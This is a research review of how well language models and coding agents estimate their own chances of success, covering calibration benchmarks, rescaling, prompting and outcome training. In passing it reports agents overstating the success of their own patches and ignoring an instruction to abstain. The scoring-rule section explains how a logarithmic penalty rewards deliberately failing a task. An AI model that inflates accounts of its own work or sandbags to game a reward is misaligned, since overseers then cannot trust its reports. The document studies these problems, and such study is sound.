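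Other studies do find the most overconfidence in weak models. On terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 points, while two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) compared four models that built small neural networks by setting the weights themselves and predicted a range for each network's score beforehand. Only the weakest model was consistently and greatly overconfident, on the problems where its networks did worse than simply predicting the average. Claude Opus tied for the best score but was the least well calibrated of the three stronger models, and its predicted ranges were too low more often than too high.

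*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* claims that weaker code models overrate themselves more. On its multiple-choice questions, Mistral and Phi-3 had low accuracy and overrated themselves, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

The paper also suggests that stronger models may be underconfident, but the measure behind this finding is doubtful. The researchers had each model compare pairs of questions and pick the one it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and rescaled them to a 0-to-1 scale. The choices show which questions a model is more confident about, but not how confident it is. If the rescaled ratings average 0.5, a model that gets 30% right will look overconfident by 20 points and one that gets 80% right will look underconfident by 30, regardless of how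 confident either model is.

The paper's correlations also don't support its claim that weaker models overrate themselves more. They indicate the opposite, that overestimation rises with performance. The figures for the comparison between models, including a correlation of 0.775 and a p-value of about 0.00000002, are identical to those for the comparison between languages. That correlation would produce that p-value across 37 languages, but across six models it would produce one of about 0.07. One set of figures is evidently a copy of the other, so the only evidence left for the claim is a graph of six older models.

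### Successive versions on the same questions

Comparing versions of one model on the same questions is a more direct way to look for a trend. Barkan and colleagues found that discrimination did not generally improve in newer and larger models, with Claude as the exception. The best evidence outside coding comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer.

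The last column below gives the Brier score of a forecaster who stated the model's overall accuracy for every question. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
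| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Both Claude lines got better at assessing their own answers with every version, and this was not mainly because they failed less often. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly fewer questions right than Sonnet 4.5 but had a clearly better Brier score. Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its calibration error fell from 0.141 to 0.069.

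Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four kinds of question. It got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so it had room to be overconfident. The underconfidence was mild, with average confidence at most about 7 points below accuracy, because that gap can't be larger than the calibration error.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models and had the worst score of all 15, well behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. It is a small, cheap model, and in the Claude and Gemini families the larger model in each generation scored better than the smaller one. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did slightly worse at high effort, with 0.121. However, it refused some questions, which the benchmark counted as guesses made with 25% confidence.

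A Claude model has also been underconfident in individual cases. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a forecasting agent built on Opus 4.6 that estimated turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent calculated 1.34 million ballots from the primary vote and past ratios, but then gave only a 25% chance that turnout would exceed 1.3 million. More than 2 million people voted. Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence may have gone too far. The example comes from a review of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so it can't show how often the agent is underconfident. In another published example, the agent gave an 85% chance to something that did not happen.

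The evidence for improvement is therefore strongest for Claude models answering short questions. The newest Claude models still overestimated their scores on the long engineering tasks in OWE-Bench.

### The missing advance estimates

All the coding results for the newest models are about attempts the models had already finished. No independent study appears to have asked Claude Fable 5.1 or 5.2, Opus 5.5, a GPT-6 model or Gemini 4 to estimate beforehand its probability of solving a coding task. *AgentTime* asked Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra beforehand only how long the work would take. The most recent estimates of success made before starting a coding task come from GLM-5.2 and the two small models on terminal tasks.

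Estimates made after an attempt are a poor substitute for forecasts made before it, because the two can differ a good deal for the same model, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Pro. A new model could be overconfident about a finished patch and still forecast its chances sensibly beforehand.

The long coding tasks built by Zeng and colleagues could be used to test whether newer models are overconfident. Opus 5.5 solves 18.5% of them in a single run, and 38 of the 69 have never been solved by any of the nine models tested. With success this rare, a model's estimates for whole tasks have much more room to be too high than too low. But Opus 5.5 passes 56.8% of the individual steps, so an estimate before each step could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction.

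## Whether recalibration, prompting or training removes the error

Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's estimates can correct them if they are too high overall, but not if they fail to distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete. How the estimates change with rescaling, new prompts and training shows how much of the error comes from each problem.

### Rescaling the estimates

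Platt scaling, a standard correction, is a more flexible version of subtraction. It converts a stated estimate p into log-odds, z, and then applies two adjustable numbers, a and b:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. Researchers choose the a and b that best fit the results of tasks the model has already attempted. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of success, but 35% succeeded. The table shows three corrections that each turn 73% into 35%.

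| Stated estimate | Corrected, a = 1 | Corrected, a = 0.2 | Corrected, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 31% | 35% |
| 73% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 64% | 41% | 35% |

If tasks with higher estimates succeed more often, the best fit keeps high and low estimates well apart. If the estimates carry no information about individual tasks, the best slope *a* is close to zero, and every task gets an estimate close to the overall success rate.

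Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's after-the-fact estimates, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs had lowered it only to 0.30. But the AUROC of the original estimates was 0.58, and Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change it, because the estimates stay in the same order. If the log-odds for working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 would put about two-thirds of the corrected estimates between 29% and 42%, and only one or two in a hundred above 50%.

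The very low ECE is itself a sign of this crowding. With 100 tasks split evenly across five confidence bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. An ECE of 0.01 is much easier to reach if nearly all the estimates fall in one band. The correction doesn't show which patches to review, but it is still useful for deciding how much review to plan, since someone who expects 35 working patches will plan more than someone who expects 73.

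Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this crowding "bucket collapse". To detect it, they compare the Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives the success rate r for every task:

skill = 1 − Brier / (r(1 − r))

One study tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on completing lines, writing functions and repairing short bugs. Platt scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) across all confidence measures from 0.32 to 0.03. For the confidence the models stated in words or numbers, though, the skill score after scaling was between −0.09 and +0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the overall success rate. Token probabilities did better in some settings, scoring up to 0.15.

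Newer work on small open models shows the same pattern. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, rescaled the average token probabilities of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, but the model solved only 6.5% of the tasks, so predicting a 6.5% chance of success every time would also have scored about 0.061. Its skill relative to that constant prediction was 0.001, and the best combination of model, measure and correction on this benchmark reached only 0.017. Because the study used token probabilities rather than stated percentages, it is stronger evidence about rescaling than about the confidence models report.

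The predictor with the lower ECE can be the worse one. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) had DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solve Python tasks over several turns, with a success rate of 35.6%. The model's rescaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. A probe of its activations had a higher ECE, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78. The probe also had the better Brier score, at 0.179 compared with 0.230 for the token probabilities.

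Rescaling also depends on having results from similar work, because the overall bias is roughly constant only for a given model on a given kind of task. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 examples to get any positive skill. When they fitted the correction on line completion and applied it to writing functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Similarly, subtracting Claude Opus 4.5's 37-point gap on SWE-bench Pro from its MarketBench estimates, which were already slightly low, would have left them 41 points too low.

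*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting a separate Platt scaling for each cluster of similar samples, instead of one for all samples. If the model succeeds more often in some clusters than in others, this can change the order of the estimates and so could raise the AUROC. The corrected estimates would then partly reflect past results in each cluster, not only the model's confidence in its work.

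### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also gave the reviewer a bug-finding prompt, which includes the line "Your job is to find problems" and lists edge cases, failure modes and gaps to look for before estimating.

| Model | Gap, ordinary review | Gap, bug-finding | Brier | AUROC | Fall in confidence, working patches | Fall in confidence, failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
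| GPT-5.2-Codex | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

All three models remained overconfident, but less so. The share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, as subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on failed patches than on good ones, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that it helped these two models distinguish between them. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

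The Brier scores weaken the case for Gemini. A Brier score includes the square of the gap, so lower estimates can improve it on their own. The smaller gap accounts for all of Gemini's improvement, nearly all of GPT's and about three-quarters of Claude's. Only Claude therefore shows much sign of having learned something from the bug hunt, and that evidence comes from 27 working patches. Even Claude's improved score of 0.26 is worse than the 0.20 it would have got by answering 27% every time.

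A task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, shows the bug-finding prompt at its best. The task was to make a new type of identifier available in search results. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields to fetch, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer noted that the added line matched how other identifiers worked and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that the function preparing the output would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

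The evidence in this case was in the repository, whereas reading the repository could not have settled the matter in the qutebrowser task. Searching for bugs probably helps most when the fault can be found in the repository. The 60-point drop is also much larger than the average drop in confidence for failed patches, which was 12 to 18 points.

The bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. For GPT, Platt scaling improved calibration more at almost no cost, provided that test results were already available to fit it on. The bug-finding prompt doesn't need test results, which is an advantage on a new project.

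Combining a model's estimates can raise both the AUROC and the gap, or lower both. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of each model's advance and after-the-fact estimates, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, each model's best result. Their gaps also grew to their widest, at 44 and 46 points. The AUROCs are too uncertain to recommend this method, but a user with past results could in principle combine the estimates this way and then rescale them.

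Prompting a model to abstain when it is unsure can fail. Rathnasuriya and Yang told four models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and said that mistakes carried a high penalty and "I don't know" carried none. The models tended to write code anyway. In one example, OpenCoder wrote a program to check whether a number was the sum of two squares, when the task asked about the difference.

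### Training on outcomes

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily lower a model's confidence in its failed attempts, so developers who want better self-predictions have to reward them directly. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder before and after instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to follow requests. Its average token probability on failing programs rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level.

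The reward must make honesty the best policy. Suppose a model's true chance of success is p and it states c. If its penalty is the squared difference between c and the outcome, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence c, and the second is smallest when c = p, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of success. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At a true chance of 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.37 for stating 70%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between c and the outcome would not be proper, because stating 0% would minimize the average penalty whenever the true chance was below 50%.

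Damani and colleagues used the squared penalty to train models on single answers. Their reward, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. This penalty can never exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so a model can get a higher reward by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic penalty, but it would score 0 if it gave an answer it knew was wrong and stated 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the honest attempt averages 0.25.

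*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends this idea to tasks with many steps. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, played text games, mainly ALFWorld, where it typed commands to carry out household tasks. With each command, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each training task, and the result of each attempt served as the correct answer for every estimate made during it.

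Training with four versions of the squared reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control version that rewarded the agent for playing well and formatting its estimates properly, but not for their accuracy, left the ECE at 0.43. The agent's success rate in ALFWorld stayed at about 20%, so its estimates improved without its play getting worse.

Much of this improvement came from learning to give low estimates. The agent's average estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16% in the trained versions. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts went on longer. Always answering 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best was about 18% better than a constant guess and the worst was no better.

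The agents did learn something beyond the average. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. For comparisons between tasks, it rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one version's gain was statistically significant. For comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable gain. Training mostly helped the agents recognise sooner which tasks they would fail. The AUROC for their first estimates, made before any feedback from the game, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

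For a coding agent, recognising hard tasks early would help a user decide which issues to delegate. Choosing the best of several patches for one issue, or stopping a run that has gone wrong, requires telling apart attempts at the same task. This ability improved somewhat in a second game, TextWorld, where the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Both games are far simpler than repository work, and the agent is small, so these results show that outcome training can work, but not how well it would work for a frontier coding agent.

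### Recognising a problem and stopping

Better estimates help only if the agent acts on them. *Agentic Self-Awareness* tested this with GPT-5.5 on altered Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that were impossible or too ambiguous to complete. In one, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should stop and give the correct reason.

GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84%) but responded correctly in only 26 (41%). Without changing the model, the researchers then ran an automated search for a better harness, including its prompts and stopping rules. Correct responses rose from 45% to 94%, but they measured this on the same tasks they used to choose the harness and didn't test it on new impossible terminal tasks. On new customer-service tasks, a harness chosen the same way didn't improve correct stopping, and the agent's success on feasible tasks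 fell from 59% to 28%.

The researchers also asked for the probability that each task was possible. On new terminal tasks, the AUROC was 0.89 with the original harness and 0.88 with a harness found by a search that rewarded both stopping and solving. The ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.14, which could be chance. On the tasks used in the search, the new harness had raised correct stopping from 53% to 77%. Much of the improvement in behaviour therefore seems to have come from rules for acting on a judgement rather than from better judgement.

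An AUROC of 0.89 is far above anything coding agents have achieved for their own patches on SWE-bench Pro, but the question was easier. An agent can often check a fact about the task, such as whether eleven records exist, but whether it will fix a bug also depends on its own ability. The agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only after work had begun, and many coding failures involve obstacles of this kind.

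### Predictors outside the model

If a model can't tell which tasks it will fail, other evidence may do better. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted results on coding tasks that their statistical model had never seen an agent attempt. They had a language model grade each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needed, and combined the grades with a numerical summary of the text. From past results they estimated how hard tasks with such features tend to be. As in AIMS's model of SWE-bench Verified results, the chance of success then depends on the agent's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, β:

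P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

| Information used | AUROC, SWE-bench Verified | AUROC, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's average success rate only | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Agent's ability and task features | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Ge and colleagues' AUROC of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for advance estimates on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, and a predictor can reach 0.66 just by telling strong agents from weak ones. A single model that knew only its own average success rate would get 0.5. Ge and colleagues' predictor could also use the reference solution and the hidden tests, which a coding agent never sees. When the language model graded tasks from the issue text alone, the AUROC was 0.72.

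These results suggest that a task's description contains usable information about its difficulty, and that past results help to extract it. It is still unknown how much better this method would predict a single model's successes than the model itself can. The method is also less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. When Ge and colleagues trained it on three other benchmarks and applied it to SWE-bench Pro, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.70.

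Other predictors use data collected while the agent works. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fit a simple statistical model to confidence signals from an agent's whole run. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, adapted the idea to agents whose token probabilities are hidden, by using a small model to calculate how unlikely each token in the transcript was. On SWE-bench Verified, this predicted crashes of individual commands with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. However, a patch can run without crashing and still be wrong.

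Predictors can also point to the part of a solution that needs checking. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained probes on a small model to estimate which lines of a larger model's code would need changing. The probes reached a skill of about 0.2. Spiess and colleagues reached 0.15 for whole programs, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

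Even a good warning can do harm if the agent responds to it badly. Grotov and Malykh used their predictor to block commands that looked likely to crash and make the agent plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, crashes fell from 21% to 15% of commands, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But it solved 44% of tasks instead of 49%, because some of the blocked commands would have worked and planning again didn't always fix the others.
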